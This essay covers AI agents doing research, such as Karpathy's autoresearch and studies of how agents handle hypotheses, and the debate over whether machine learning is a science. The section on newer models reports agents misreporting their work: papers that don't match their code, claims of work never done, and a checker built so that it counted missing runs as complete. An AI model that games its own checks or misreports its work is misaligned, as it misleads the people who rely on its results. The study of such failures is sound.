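Early in 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, which gives an agent a training program to improve. As *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* explains, the agent may edit only one file, the training code, and cannot change the data preparation or the evaluation. It makes a change and trains a small model for about five minutes. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it in the next trial. Otherwise it discards the change. Every run gets the same amount of time, so a change can't improve the score just because the model trained for longer. The agent reads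 the history of earlier changes before it chooses another.

In two days the agent ran about 700 experiments on nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a model as good as GPT-2, and found about 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, although Karpathy had already tuned the program well. One fixed an oversight in nanochat's version of QK-norm, the rescaling that stopped Marin's loss spikes. Rescaling keeps the comparisons between tokens within a fixed range, so the model may spread its attention too evenly. Multiplying the comparisons afterwards can prevent this, but Karpathy's version had no multiplier.

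With 700 trials, the selection effect could have let in a few useless changes. But the final figure comes from a separate test of the changes together, because the two-hour run is much longer than any of the trials.

Some critics said that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for tuning models automatically. According to Fortune (2026), AutoML programs tend to pick changes at random or by imitating evolution, whereas an agent can read research papers and develop hypotheses about what might help. Karpathy replied that one kind of AutoML was much less powerful than his agent. The agent may well propose better changes because it has reasons for them. But whether a change is kept depends only on the score, so an improvement stays even if the agent's reason for it was wrong, and the agent doesn't have to revise any explanation when a change fails.

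*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other cases in which agents did better than human experts, including speeding up the training of GPT-2-sized models and using weak models to train stronger ones. In each case, a program could score every attempt.

### How agents treated evidence in 25,000 runs

Many research questions have no such score, because the aim is to find out something hidden. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of task in more than 25,000 runs across eight domains. In four, including molecular simulation and operating an atomic force microscope, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure correctly. In three, it had to infer something it couldn't see: which ions were in a solution, what structure a molecule had, or how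 a circuit was wired. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell between the two kinds.

In the circuit task, an agent can measure the resistance between any two points and has to infer the circuit from the readings. A reading of 2 ohms fits a single 2-ohm resistor, two 1-ohm resistors in series, or two 4-ohm resistors in parallel. Repeating the measurement won't distinguish these possibilities, so the agent has to think of them and then choose another pair of points for which they predict different readings.

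Ríos-García and colleagues sampled traces and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label each step as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, judging a result, updating a belief or committing to a conclusion. The model then linked steps, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. The team searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. For example, they counted a trace as having ignored evidence if the agent obtained a result and went on without using it.

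| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| No belief ever updated | 71% |
| Evidence gathered and then ignored | 68% |
| Hypothesis suggested by evidence | 65% |
| Hypothesis stated but never tested | 53% |
| Belief revised after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In 65% of traces, agents formed a hypothesis from evidence, the step Peirce called abduction. They usually left out the testing and revision that should follow.

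The agents ignored evidence most often in the domains where they did best. They ignored it in 82% of traces from the procedural domains, where the leading agents came close to full marks on the more guided tasks. They ignored it in 60% of traces from the domains that required inference, where even the best agent scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the two chemistry tasks. Ignoring an intermediate result does little harm when an agent is following a reliable procedure, but an agent identifying an unknown ion may miss its only clue.

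The team also started agents off with steps from an earlier successful run. In the procedural domains, one or two steps raised the success rate. In chemical analysis, molecular structure and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

### How far to trust the labels

The percentages are shares of traces that contain a pattern, so the 68% doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence, and the 26% isn't the share of refuted hypotheses that agents gave up. Some of the 71% of traces without an update may come from agents that had nothing to revise because their first idea was right.

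The labelling model was also one of the three models under test. On 25 traces, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and an expert had revised the labelling instructions until the labels matched the expert's own reading.

The three models are old by the standards of late 2026. Of the two commercial ones, GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Two of the three also lacked much of the chemistry needed for molecular structure and synthesis planning, so poor reasoning wasn't the only reason they failed on those tasks.

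The one machine learning task was procedural. Agents had to download data on materials and train a standard model to predict a property with the required accuracy. This resembles a student exercise more than the work in the case histories, because there was nothing to discover about how learning works.

Ríos-García and colleagues write that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the task "as a human practitioner would", but they labelled only traces from agents. People also fail to revise their theories promptly. When a result surprised them, the biologists Dunbar observed usually blamed the method first, but they followed up most of these results. An agent that ignores a surprising result cannot find out whether the method or the theory was wrong.

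### Giving up on a hypothesis too soon

Newer agents have made a nearly opposite mistake. In mid-2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for GPUs. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

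The agents did all the engineering with almost no help and began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had started with. But they rejected these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on detection tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours writing and refining a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the human researchers, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude this from a few failures.

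Some invented numbers show why the leap was too large. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a small test would detect the effect only 30% of the time if it were real and give a false alarm 5% of the time if it weren't. After a failed test, the chance that the idea is right is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%.

The researcher has learned very little. If the test would have detected a real effect 90% of the time, the same failure would have lowered the chance that the effect is real to about 10%.

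The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it stopped after five hours because the first method gave some positive results. Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new idea. According to David Africa, one of the human reviewers, the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

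Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding honestly, as the textbook standard requires, but it ran tests too small to be conclusive and contributed nothing new. An agent can follow the textbook steps in order and still do poor research if its tests are weak and it has no good idea to replace a failed one.

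Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them to report a negative result instead of starting over. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

### Newer models on open problems

A larger test gave similar results. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. About half of the 15 resulting problems were exploratory, such as finding out where a method breaks down. Nine agents attempted all 15, and none of the 135 submissions met every condition.

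That result is partly due to strict grading, since one missed condition is enough to fail. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 84% of the conditions specific to each problem, although it was also the judge. No scientist had carried out the follow-ups, so it isn't known how many conditions a human team would have met. The 114 submissions that failed the integrity check are harder to excuse. In 90 of them the paper didn't match its code, and 68 reported work the agent hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this check too, passing it on 11 of its 15 papers.

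The team read 64 of the traces in detail. In 34 of them, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or carried on with a poor solution instead of trying to fix it. In 58, it checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 left four of its planned runs out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a checker that took its list of runs from the same program, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete even though the four were missing.

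The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's work, such as planning a research project, and grades the results by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models scored 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The tasks also include work such as graphic design, so the result doesn't show whether the newest models revise their hypotheses any better.

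### Making agents record and revise their beliefs

If agents seldom revise hypotheses by themselves, software can require them to by enforcing a procedure close to the textbook method. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a register in which an agent must enter each hypothesis with an estimate of its probability. The agent can change that estimate only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can mark a hypothesis as supported once the probability reaches 0.8, and as refuted once it falls to 0.2. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it shelves the hypothesis and gives a reason.

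The agents had to work out which crystal structures a simulation program would favour, and why. In one run, a standard explanation based on electron states started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14. The agent refined it, and the new version fell from 0.58 to 0.18. The agent then looked for the exception among a different set of atoms in the crystal, which became part of its final rule. Without the register, a reader would have had to piece this together from long, disorganised logs.

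Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that planned, acted and planned again, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its recorded research steps on tests and none on updating a belief. The experiment's design partly explains this difference, because only the other agent had a place to record beliefs, and the difference doesn't show that recording them led to better answers. The belief-recording agent also assigned its own probabilities, and none of the hypotheses that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Either it judged its best ideas well or it didn't test them hard enough.

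Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, provide evidence about the answers. In their main test, agents ran experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws and had to work out the laws. EvoSCM makes the agent keep several competing hypotheses, each written as a causal model: a diagram of which quantities affect which, with an equation for each effect. The agent goes through a cycle:

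1. It looks for an experiment on which the hypotheses disagree.
2. It records what each hypothesis predicts.
3. It runs the experiment and notes where each prediction failed.
4. It edits the equations or the diagram to fix the failure, and rejects any new version that contradicts earlier results.

With GPT-5.5 as the model, the agent succeeded on 56% of single attempts, compared with 7% for an ordinary agent, and needed about a quarter fewer experiments. Both agents used the same model, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

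The result also qualifies a conclusion by Ríos-García and colleagues. They attributed only 1.5% of the explained variation in success to the scaffold (the software around the model that formats its instructions and runs its commands) and concluded that better scaffolds alone could not fix agents' reasoning. But they compared only two fairly similar scaffolds, and EvoSCM, which is also a scaffold, made a large difference.

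Stating hypotheses in words doesn't seem to be enough. Zhao and colleagues also tested PiEvo, a method that revises scientific principles written in ordinary language, and it succeeded on 9% of single attempts, hardly better than the ordinary agent. It probably helped EvoSCM that its hypotheses made numerical predictions, which a program could check against all the earlier data. The comparison is limited because the inventors of EvoSCM also ran its rivals, as is common, and the percentages suggest that the test had only 11 different worlds. These worlds also suited EvoSCM because causal models could describe them.

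### What 936 agent studies found

The largest record so far comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models. People chose the topics and set the budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

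Only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported, whereas 94% of the AI papers in Gundersen and Kjensmo's sample had a positive main result. The agents had less reason to hide failures, because the organisers gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. No study was left out because a conference had rejected it. The low figure suggests how different the published record might look under different rewards, but it doesn't show that agents are naturally more honest than people.

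Some agents also revised their claims. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected themselves before publication. In another case, an agent learned of faults in other submissions, checked its own and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the paper.

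The agents were worse at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated the result as proof that no effect existed, the same mistake as in the detection paper. At one point, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

Agent studies also produced fewer new ideas. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies of continual learning (learning new things without forgetting old ones) with 166 human papers. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark or similar concept, compared with 20% of the agent studies. Most agent studies only identified a problem in a test that the agent had built. But the human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which favour new ideas, while the agent studies had passed no such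 filter. In a fairer comparison with 202 human preprints, two AI models rated the agent studies only 0.39 points out of 10 lower on novelty and about two points higher on rigour. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory.

In mathematics, agents can produce explanations as well as results. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents that chose their own directions without a coordinator and found new results on five problems. One was a new arrangement of 604 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere. The agents also proved theorems about why their constructions worked. Other agents or a program can check a construction or proof in full, so mathematicians and their agents can clearly tell whether an explanation is right, which experimental researchers can rarely do.

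### What carries over to human researchers

The result of Karpathy's loop depends more on the procedure than on who carries it out. People who try many changes and keep those that raise the score should also be able to improve a system without a correct explanation, as they did with batch normalisation and gated units. So steadily rising benchmark scores are poor evidence that anyone in a field understands why its methods work.

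However, the loop started from a program that people had designed, with components that took researchers years to invent. Cutting that program's training time by 11% doesn't show that a similar search could have produced the design in the first place. A loop of five-minute trials also can't test an idea that helps only in a large model or only after several other changes.

The evidence that revising hypotheses matters when something is hidden should also carry over in part. A person or agent that never considers the right kind of circuit can't choose the measurement that would reveal it. EvoSCM's success fits the robot tank experiments, in which students who first listed several hypotheses needed far fewer trials.

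The percentages don't apply to human researchers, because they describe particular models, which change every few months and have different weaknesses from people. A human researcher with 110 hours left would probably not spend them polishing a paper that kept failing internal reviews, and can think about a failed idea for a year. Agents may also look worse partly because a trace records every wrong turn, while people forget some of theirs and tidy up their accounts. A fair comparison would give chemists the same unknown solutions as the agents, ask them to think aloud and label their transcripts by the same rules.

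## What the evidence implies for calling machine learning a science

Karpathy's loop improved a program without anyone needing to know why the improvements worked. Some researchers had complained for years that the same is true of machine learning as a whole. In an award speech at the NIPS conference in December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported.

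### The charge of alchemy

In *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Hutson reports Rahimi's charge that researchers don't know why some algorithms work and others don't, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another. Rahimi did not say that the methods fail. Hutson also separates this charge from the problem of reproducibility.

Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy was partly a compliment. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying that "alchemy worked", since alchemists developed dyes, medicines and ways of making glass. They also believed that they could make gold and that leeches cured disease. The comparison is weakest for these false beliefs, because a machine learning researcher can usually measure within days whether a recipe lowers the loss, whereas a patient treated with leeches might have recovered anyway. But measurement doesn't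 catch every error, and claims that new optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW lasted until someone tuned AdamW properly.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi called the problem one of pedagogy. He argued that experts build intuitions by running a great many experiments but talk about entire models instead of small building blocks, so newcomers see something like magic. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let experts pass on what they knew. Many people had taken him to be asking for more mathematics, but he wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help." In a paper the next year, he and several colleagues recommended ablations and basic sanity tests. This is a modest request, and Hugging Face's trials for SmolLM3 meet much of it.

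*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) called for practices such as experiments that consider and rule out alternative hypotheses. It also conceded that recent progress had come "despite frequent departures from these ideals". If the field advances without meeting these ideals, anyone who wants it to change has to explain what it would gain by following them.

### Invention before understanding

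In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good but argued that inventing new methods is a separate goal, and that inventions have "almost always" come before the theory that explains them. Some of his five examples hold up better than others.

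| Invention | Theory that LeCun says came later | Does the order hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and telescope | Optics | Partly. Kepler explained the telescope in 1611, three years after it appeared, but scholars had studied reflection and refraction since antiquity |
| Steam engine | Thermodynamics | Yes. Newcomen's engine dates from 1712 and Carnot's theory from 1824 |
| Aeroplane | Aerodynamics | Largely. Most of the useful theory of wings came after the first flight in 1903 |
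| Radio | Information theory | Yes, but Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism had predicted radio waves about 20 years before Hertz produced them |
| Computer | Computer science | Doubtful. Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one |

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe steam and flight much as LeCun does, with the invention coming before the theory. They add that the theories proved useful, since aerodynamics led to better aircraft and also explained how birds fly. For other inventions, the theory came first. Einstein described the process behind the laser in 1917, but nobody built one until 1960. It is therefore safer to say that invention "often" precedes theory than that it "almost always" does.

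The list also includes only things that worked. No theory ever came to support recipes for making gold, though someone in 1600 could have defended them by saying that one would come later.

Even where invention precedes theory, whether researchers tested their hypotheses is a separate question. The Wright brothers flew without a mature theory of lift, but in 1901 they had compared scores of model wings in a wind tunnel because the published figures did not match their gliders' performance. Their case supports LeCun against anyone who wants theorems first, but it doesn't support researchers who skip experiments like these.

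LeCun had a better example from his own field. Neural networks have loss functions with many hills and valleys, so nobody could guarantee that training would reach a good solution. By his account, the field therefore abandoned them for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. Researchers turned instead to "convex" methods, whose loss has a single valley and allows proofs. He compared this to searching for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. If his history is right, the demand for understanding delayed progress in machine learning by a decade.

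*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a reply on a blog about theoretical computer science, grants that searching under the streetlight is a bad way to find keys, but points out that someone who wants to learn the terrain may do well to start where the light is good and work outwards. LeCun's example is an argument against refusing to use what nobody understands, but Rahimi had not proposed that. Understanding can also lead to inventions. Gal reports in *The Science of Deep Learning* that the theory of dropout led to new designs for image networks, which improved on the best existing results.

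Zico Kolter (2024) later offered what the subtitle of his talk calls "a lukewarm defense of alchemy" in *Is this really science?*, a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop on scientific methods for neural networks. LeCun's history supports a defense only about that strong. Building things that nobody can yet explain is a normal and productive stage, but the history doesn't show that it can replace checking the explanations people do give.

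### Races and controlled experiments

The call to check explanations is older than deep learning. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) complained that in most studies of algorithms, a researcher tests a new idea against known algorithms on standard problems and publishes if it wins. This competitive testing, as he called it, shows which algorithm is faster but not why, because each one contains all its inventor's cleverest devices and differs from its rivals in many ways at once. He compared it to basing structural engineering on contests to build whole bridges. He proposed controlled experiments instead, which he called scientific testing.

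His example is the satisfiability problem, in which a program must decide whether any assignment of true and false to some variables makes every formula on a list true. One small list is:

- x₁ or x₂
- x₁ or not x₂
- not x₁ or x₂
- not x₁ or not x₂

A branching program might first set x₁ to true. That satisfies the first two formulas and reduces the others to "x₂" and "not x₂", which contradict each other. Setting x₁ to false leaves the same contradiction, so the list has no solution. On a long list, the program's speed depends heavily on which variable it tries first.

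Hooker and a colleague wanted to know why some rules for choosing the variable beat others. One possible explanation was that good rules lead to smaller problems that are more likely to have a solution, and another was that they simplify the remaining problem as much as possible. They built mathematical models of both ideas, worked out which rules should do best under each, and tested the rules in deliberately plain programs. The results contradicted the first idea's predictions and agreed with the second's. By the usual standard, the study had contributed nothing because other programs were faster. Hooker thought journals should publish even an algorithm's miserable failure if people can learn from it.

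Shazeer's comparison of gated units was a competitive test in Hooker's sense, though an unusually fair one, because it measured which units performed best. Santurkar and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test an explanation when they added noise to a batch-normalised network.

Hooker was also suspicious of benchmarks even when nobody cheated. A problem usually enters the standard set through a paper whose algorithm solved it. Later algorithms with different strengths then do poorly on that set, so fewer people publish them, and the problems and algorithms end up suiting each other. He would keep benchmarks for development, where people compare finished products, and use controlled experiments for research.

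Hooker's bridge comparison has a weak point, though. Engineers can learn from a single beam in a laboratory because they know how to calculate what beams will do together. Machine learning researchers mostly can't make an equivalent calculation, so a small trial can miss what a change like QK-norm does for a large model. Hooker's own field has a similar problem. Random satisfiability problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value, but practical problems with the same ratio vary widely in difficulty. He proposes controlling for more factors, and admits that finding the right ones takes insight and trial and error. His controlled experiments therefore depend on exploratory research.

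Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, accept that exploration comes first. They call it "explorimentation", poking around to see what happens, and say it can guide a hypothesis but isn't enough to make the work scientific. They want researchers to state a hypothesis and choose a statistical test before collecting data, as particle physicists do. For a new activation function, they suggest writing

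performance = baseline performance + μ × expected improvement

If μ is 1, the function does what the researcher predicted, and if μ is 0, it does nothing. The dataset, optimizer and hyperparameters also affect the score. Physicists call such influences nuisance parameters and include them in the margin of error.

In an invented example, a researcher predicts a gain of 2 points, but the average gain across many datasets and settings is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.6. The estimate of μ, the measured gain divided by the predicted gain, is then 0.45, with a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 1.04. This interval includes both 0 and 1, so the experiment can't distinguish the predicted effect from no effect. Forde and Paganini think it plausible that a significant share of papers claiming the best results have this problem without the researchers knowing it.

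Particle physicists can use the Standard Model, their accepted theory of matter, to calculate what to expect if a new idea is false. Machine learning researchers have no comparable theory, so someone who had to predict the gain from a new activation function would mostly be guessing. Even at the Large Hadron Collider, some searches are exploratory, as Beauchemin and Staley showed. Forde and Paganini reply that rough, cautious estimates will do for now, and that people should measure the main effects before attempting a theory of everything. They also describe the scientific method as a "social contract" that helps a community, not the only path to knowledge, which makes their position easier to defend than the textbook's.

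They know that hypothesis testing can go wrong too, since it has encouraged researchers in other fields to hunt for significant results. They propose preregistration as a remedy and cite a survey of 127 preregistered studies in biomedicine and psychology, 61% of which had negative results. In Gundersen and Kjensmo's sample of AI papers, the figure was 6%. The fields and definitions differ, but a gap that large is probably due in part to which results get published.

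People have repeatedly asked machine learning researchers to test their explanations. Gal wrote in 2015 that deep learning had overlooked falsification. In 2026, the announcement of ICLR's workshop *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning* still described testing hypotheses with controlled experiments as "largely underexplored". Hooker's paper had given similar advice 31 years earlier, so a lack of advice is unlikely to be what holds researchers back. A researcher whose method outperforms others has an obvious result to publish, but one who refutes an explanation often has to persuade reviewers that the result matters.

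### Benchmarks as a way of producing knowledge

The statistician David Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that the field moves quickly because researchers share data, share code that anyone can rerun, and compete on tasks with a public score. All three practices are older, but they became nearly effortless in the 2010s. A researcher can now hear of a result, rerun it within minutes, change something and post a new score, which others then try to beat.

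Donoho argues that progress slows if shared data, shared code or a common task is missing. Without shared data, nobody can compare results. The million-dollar Netflix Challenge had data and a score, but the teams generally didn't share code, so others could not build on their work. If researchers share data and code but have no common task, they have no score that everyone cares about improving.

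He even thinks these practices matter more than deep learning. He argues that if neural networks had not won the ImageNet contest in 2012, other methods could have produced much of the same progress with the same investment. As support, he notes that competitions in earlier decades brought steady gains in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech with older techniques. Nobody can rerun history to test this conjecture, and steady gains on a few narrow tasks don't show that another method would have led to today's language models.

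Donoho acknowledges that a winning entry may be "a set of random tweaks with no rhyme or reason" that came first by luck. He relies on the community to examine the code and discard such entries. The record is mixed, since better designs did win out on ImageNet, but researchers in some other areas overlooked weak baselines for years.

Moritz Hardt, who helped create the Ladder leaderboard and ImageNot, defends benchmarks while accepting nearly every criticism of them. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians said to lock the test set away, but researchers put it on the internet, and more than 15,000 papers used the tiny images of CIFAR-10. Yet models rank largely the same on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking carries over to many other datasets.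 Hardt concludes that a benchmark produces a ranking, because the scores themselves don't carry over, as was also the case with ImageNot.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* explains that Hardt adapts the philosopher Michael Strevens's "iron rule" of modern science, under which scientists can get their ideas anywhere but must settle their arguments by empirical tests. In machine learning, the fixed division into training and test data serves as that rule. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* puts it more bluntly, saying that "anything goes" and the benchmark is the only restraint. Popper didn't mind where ideas came from either, but he wanted the test to bear on a hypothesis.

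A ranking on an image benchmark shows only that one model labels the benchmark's images better than another. A researcher needs a further argument to conclude that the model is better at vision in general. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies their theory of validity to machine learning models.

Hardt also thinks the conditions that kept rankings stable have largely disappeared. Language models learn from different text, so a worse model may have "crammed better for the test". And many benchmarks now combine a large number of tasks into one ranking, so adding an irrelevant model can change the order of the others. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks, and a model earns a point for each rival it beats on each task. Model A beats B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads by 3 points to 2. Someone then adds a weak model,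 C, which comes last on A's three best tasks, but on the other two beats A and loses to B. A now has 6 points, B has 7 and C has 2, so B leads even though neither A nor B has changed.

Using models as judges doesn't solve the problem. They are biased towards their own answers, and when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. Although Hardt is one of the strongest defenders of benchmarks, he thinks the field "got away with it mostly by sheer luck" for so long. He proposes that future research find out why benchmarks worked.

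### A theory in the making

Simon and colleagues think that an explanation of deep learning itself is on the way. They call it learning mechanics. It would predict coarse quantities such as the loss without following every parameter, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They have five kinds of evidence:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. A deep network without its nonlinear steps, for example, learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.
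- Networks become easier to analyse as their width approaches infinity, which is where maximal update parametrization came from.
- Some coarse measurements follow simple formulas, as in scaling laws.
- Researchers can work out how certain hyperparameters trade off. In the simplest training method, someone who doubles both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, and halves the number of steps, gets nearly the same training run.
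- Different designs often arrive at similar results. Two image generators with quite different designs can turn the same random noise into almost identical pictures.

Many theorists assume that a real network approximates an infinite one, and that its finite size saves money but generally makes it worse. Simon and colleagues say this assumption would be refuted if finite size had some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

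Although they are optimistic, they concede much of what Rahimi said. Practitioners still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error, theory plays little role in daily work, and the training of large models "remains more alchemy than science".

*Quick Paper Review*, a response from the AI safety community, finds a stronger case for some theory than for a useful or broad one. It objects that learning mechanics has mostly explained things people already knew. The notable exception is the rules for scaling hyperparameters, which people can also derive by experiment or from toy models. The reviewer reports hearing from engineers that the academic theories haven't helped with language models. The theory also doesn't address which algorithm a particular network has learned, which many safety researchers want to know.

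Simon and colleagues anticipated some of these objections, and answer that major sciences took decades to develop and that "local theories" of small parts of deep learning are useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. Their examples include optimizers with a theoretical motivation, but these support the argument less than they seem to, because batch normalisation also had a theoretical motivation, which was wrong. Maximal update parametrization is a better example, because its prediction about large models could easily have failed, and the existence of an easier derivation doesn't change that. But one clear success in hyperparameters is limited support for a title about deep learning as a whole.

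Because the theory connects only weakly to the largest models, one reader of the review concluded instead that the missing complexity must lie in the data. The reviewer replied that the random-label experiments of 2016 had already shown that a theory must take account of what a network is trained to learn. Simon and colleagues also want a theory of data, which they list among their open problems.

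### What the disagreement is about

People disagree about whether a science must explain or only predict. Balmer's formula predicted hydrogen's spectral lines before anyone could explain them, which favours counting prediction as enough. Machine learning has a similar claim, because researchers can forecast the loss of an expensive training run. But an unexplained regularity can end without warning. Researchers relied on stable benchmark rankings for years without knowing what kept them stable, so they had little reason to expect that language models would disrupt them.

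LeCun's argument that invention can come before theory is compatible with Forde and Paganini's argument that a hypothesis should come before the data that test it. Jamie Simon has argued in a separate essay that no working science follows the sequence taught in school, and Dunbar's records of biologists support him on the order of work. But those biologists usually checked surprising results before they changed a theory.

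Whether machine learning is a science depends partly on whether it is one activity. Hooker separated research from development. Simon and colleagues call applied deep learning engineering, which people judge by benchmarks, and say that a scientist of deep learning should be judged by what others come to understand. On this view, LeCun and Rahimi disagreed little, because LeCun was defending the engineers and Rahimi was asking for more scientists.

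The division is less clear in practice because one paper often contains both kinds of work, as the original batch normalisation paper did. It is safer to classify individual claims than people or papers, and to ask whether each claim involved a risky prediction, whether it explains anything, and whether anyone would find out if it were wrong.

### A scaling law and the edge of stability

Scaling laws are an engineering result whose main purpose is to help a team use its computation well. The best contrast in Simon and colleagues' survey is the edge of stability, a discovery that people have pursued mainly to understand what happens during training.

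It starts from simple algebra. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the loss is roughly ½λw², where w is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature, which says how sharply the valley bends. The slope is λw, so a training step with learning rate η gives

w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If η is 0.01 and λ is 190, each step multiplies w by −0.9. The parameter jumps from side to side but gets closer to the bottom. If λ is 210, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and the jumps grow without limit. The boundary between these cases is λ = 2/η, which is 200 here.

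In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset at every step and found that the sharpest curvature rose to 2/η, then hovered there or slightly above. Training did not break down, though one would expect successful training to stay well below that boundary. In 2022 Alex Damian and colleagues explained why. Because a real valley isn't a perfect parabola, the jumps push the parameters towards a flatter region as they grow. The curvature falls, the jumps shrink, and the curvature starts to climb again. By 2025 Cohen, Damian and others had equations for the average path of training, which closely matched the paths of real networks.

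| Criterion | Scaling laws | Edge of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Risky prediction | Strong. Teams fixed forecasts before large runs and came close | Strong within limits. The equations follow real networks, but mainly when each step uses the full dataset |
| Explanation | Weak. Several theories compete, and none reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings | Good on why the curvature stops rising, poor on why it rises |
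| Correction of error | Strong. Later teams corrected the 2020 law and then the constants of the 2022 one | Good. Measurements upset a common assumption, and a general account followed several partial ones |

Neither the scaling law nor the edge of stability is alchemy. The scaling law is reliable but unexplained. The edge of stability is closer to the textbook's idea of a theory, although it began with an unexpected measurement. It has had less practical effect than the scaling law so far, and Simon and colleagues still list as an open question how the curvature influences what a network learns.

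The third criterion depends partly on whether anyone has a reason to check a claim. A team about to use a month of computing based on a scaling law will probably test the law first, and will certainly notice if the forecast fails. Other claims have nobody relying on them in this way. A weak baseline mainly hurts the people whose method lost the comparison. The outdated textbook account of overfitting harmed few models, because the people who built large networks had stopped following it.
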